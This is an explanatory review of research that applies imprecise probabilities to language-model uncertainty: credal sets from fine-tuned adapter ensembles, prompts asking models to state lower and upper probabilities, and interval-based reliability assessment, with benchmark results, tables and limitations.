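The experiments used Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in versions with seven to nine billion parameters. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, the systems gave a single answer on 73% to 91% of questions and were right on 89% to 98% of those. The sets they returned averaged 1.1 to 1.5 options.

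To check the intervals, the researchers grouped questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval and compared each group's accuracy with its average bounds. Accuracy fell within the bounds in 24 of 30 groups, without any calibration step. The width of the intervals made this easier to achieve, since they averaged 0.40 to 0.48 wide across the groups, depending on the model and benchmark. In the other six groups, accuracy was below the lower bound, so the systems were overconfident. Five of these groups were on ARC-Challenge, for which the researchers reused adapters trained on OpenBookQA. For example, Gemma's most confident group on ARC-Challenge had an interval of 0.97 to 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.95.

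The most encouraging result is on CoQA, where replacing the passage with one that doesn't support the answer reduced the share of questions on which the systems committed to an answer from 31–48% to 4–8%. Only 22–33% of the remaining answers were correct. On OpenBookQA, replacing the supporting fact reduced commitment only from 87–92% to 65–71%, but about 89–96% of the committed answers were still correct. The models could evidently answer many of those questions without the fact.

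The method can also withhold answers for trivial reasons. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the systems answered only 1% to 6% of questions when given the relevant passage, although their best answers were right 76% to 86% of the time. One adapter wrote answers in lower case while the others used capitals, and the search left about 80% of the probability unexplored. A wide interval can therefore reflect differences in formatting rather than ignorance of the facts.

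### Averaging the same adapters

A deep ensemble would normally average the five adapters' probabilities and use the entropy of the average as its measure of uncertainty. The researchers included this as a control. Each method ranked the same answers by how sure it was of them and withheld the least certain 20%. The table gives the accuracy on the rest, with the credal result first and the averaged one second:

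| Benchmark | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.850 / 0.845 | 0.845 / 0.840 | 0.825 / 0.743 |
| TriviaQA with the passage | 0.915 / 0.920 | 0.920 / 0.940 | 0.860 / 0.905 |
| TriviaQA without it | 0.845 / 0.835 | 0.865 / 0.850 | 0.620 / 0.660 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.980 / 0.965 | 0.980 / 0.978 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.953 / 0.950 | 0.890 / 0.810 | 0.938 / 0.940 |

The credal ranking scores higher in ten of the fifteen comparisons, but usually by very little. Each method answered 200 of CoQA's 250 test questions, so Gemma's 0.850 against 0.845 is a difference of one question. The two large gaps, for Qwen on CoQA and Llama on ARC-Challenge, shrink by more than half if the averaged adapters are ranked by mutual information instead of entropy. Fine-tuning improves the scores much more than the credal set does. On CoQA, Gemma scored 0.795 without adapters and up to 0.835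 with a Bayesian method based on a single adapter.

The credal bounds were more useful for detecting that a passage had been replaced. On TriviaQA with Gemma, the lower probability separated altered from intact questions with an AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.723 for the best score from the averaged adapters. With Qwen, however, the averaged adapters did better. After comparing several such scores, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* concludes that the ensemble separates the two kinds of question, and that the credal set contributes the decision about when to answer. The credal rule has some value for that decision. The researchers gave the averaged adapters a threshold that made them answer as many intact CoQA questions as the credal rule did, and with Gemma they answered more than twice as many altered questions as the rule did.

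Like the members of any ensemble, the adapters can all make the same mistake. The risk is high here because they are small additions to one model, so an error from its original training can survive in all of them. The adapters can also agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The Gemma system committed on 97% of 250 harmful requests, always to a refusal, but on 38% of harmless instructions. Its adapters agreed on the harmful requests because they had inherited the same safety training.

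Running five adapters takes about five times as much computation as running one. For open-ended answers, the search took 7 to 12 seconds per CoQA question, and judging which answers meant the same took another 5 to 12 seconds. Sampling 16 answers from a single model and measuring how much their meanings varied took 2 to 3 seconds. The tests covered only answers of at most 32 tokens, so they don't show how the method would handle a long report, in which some claims may be well supported and others not.

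### Asking for lower and upper probabilities

The credal method needs the probability that each adapter gives to every token. Most of the strongest models are closed, and their users generally can't get this information. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, therefore ask the model to state its uncertainty in words and numbers. They use four prompts:

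- **Intervals:** for each possible answer, give the smallest probability you consider plausible and the largest you consider defensible. The lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1.
- **Repeated probabilities:** give one probability for each answer. The program asks five times, or asks several models, and takes the lowest and highest figures.
- **Possibility scores:** say how plausible each answer is, from 0 to 1, and how plausible it is that the correct answer is missing from the list. The scores need not add up to 1.
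- **Betting prices:** say how much you would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the answer is correct. The prices must add up to exactly $1.

If a reply breaks the rules for intervals or prices, the program prompts the model again. The betting prompt is meant to measure the ambiguity of the question, and the other three are meant to measure the model's lack of knowledge. Because the prices must total $1, they form a single probability distribution, unlike Walley's buying prices.

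The width of an answer's probability interval measures ignorance about that answer. For a whole list of answers, Yang and colleagues measure ignorance as 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. If a model gives three answers lower probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.3.

They first tested the prompts on an artificial puzzle in which they could control both kinds of uncertainty. GPT-5 mini saw examples of words changed by a hidden rule, which replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and then rotated the letters by one place. A program also changed some letters to lower case at random. These random changes made several outputs equally valid, while more examples helped the model work out the rule. With 80 examples, more random changes increased the uncertainty measured by the betting prompt but hardly affected the widths of the intervals. When the random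 changes were held constant, the intervals narrowed as more examples reduced the model's errors. Ordinary stated confidence remained low even as the errors fell. This is good evidence that the two prompts measure different things, at least in this kind of puzzle.

The next test used real questions, with 200 from each benchmark and five repetitions. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions, and MAQA and AmbigQA have open-ended ones, from which Yang and colleagues took those with a single correct answer. The figures are AUROC scores for separating the model's wrong answers from its right ones:

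| Model and benchmark | One stated confidence | Confidence in the best of four answers | Stated interval | Five repeated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
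| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Asking for an interval instead of a single confidence figure improved the score by 0.04 to 0.06 with Gemini but did not improve it with GPT-5. Repeating the question gave the best results for GPT-5 but the worst in the comparison for Gemini on AmbigQA. The interval prompt costs about as much as asking for ordinary confidence, and less than half as much as the only earlier method in the comparison that separates ambiguity from lack of knowledge. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

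A stated interval is text the model has produced, and it may not reflect anything in the computation behind the answer. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5's and Gemini's intervals were related to their choices. On AmbigQA, the rule of choosing the answer with the highest lower probability matched the models' answers more often than any other rule tested, including maximising expected utility. But a model could produce the same pattern by choosing an answer first and then writing numbers to match. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully verify the assumption that stated uncertainty is roughly rational. Their tests on real questions also measure only how well the interval widths rank questions, not whether the intervals are calibrated. A more direct test would compare an open model's stated intervals with the spread of probabilities across several adapters.

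### Assessing a model from outside

Imprecise probability can also describe what a tester doesn't know about a model. This requires only a record of the model's successes and failures, so it works even when the model's probabilities are hidden. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing. That probability depends on the operational profile, the mix of tasks a particular user will give the model.

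Their method arranges tasks in a hierarchy of domains and subdomains, so that results in one subdomain can inform estimates for related ones. Like a robust Bayesian analysis, it uses a set of priors and reports the resulting range of conclusions. Suppose the range is 95% to 97% for success on a coding task and 80% to 90% for a legal one. A user whose tasks are 90% coding and 10% legal can then expect a success rate between 93.5% and 96.3%. For a user who divides tasks equally between the two, the range is 87.5% to 93.5%. If the first user's tasks succeeded independently at a constant rate within the first user's range, the probability of ten successes in a row would be between 51% and 69%.

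Assuming that failures are independent is often unrealistic for AI agents, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn against applying their results to agents or to tasks with very long inputs, which need a model of how failures depend on one another. They also describe three open problems, which are defining what counts as a failure, estimating how people will use a model, and obtaining sets of priors from experts. The first two affect any reliability estimate, whether or not it uses intervals.

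None of these studies reports using its method in a deployed product. The random-set and credal systems ran on small open models and public benchmarks. Yang and colleagues tested commercial models, but with research questions rather than customer requests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also used benchmark data and have published their software.
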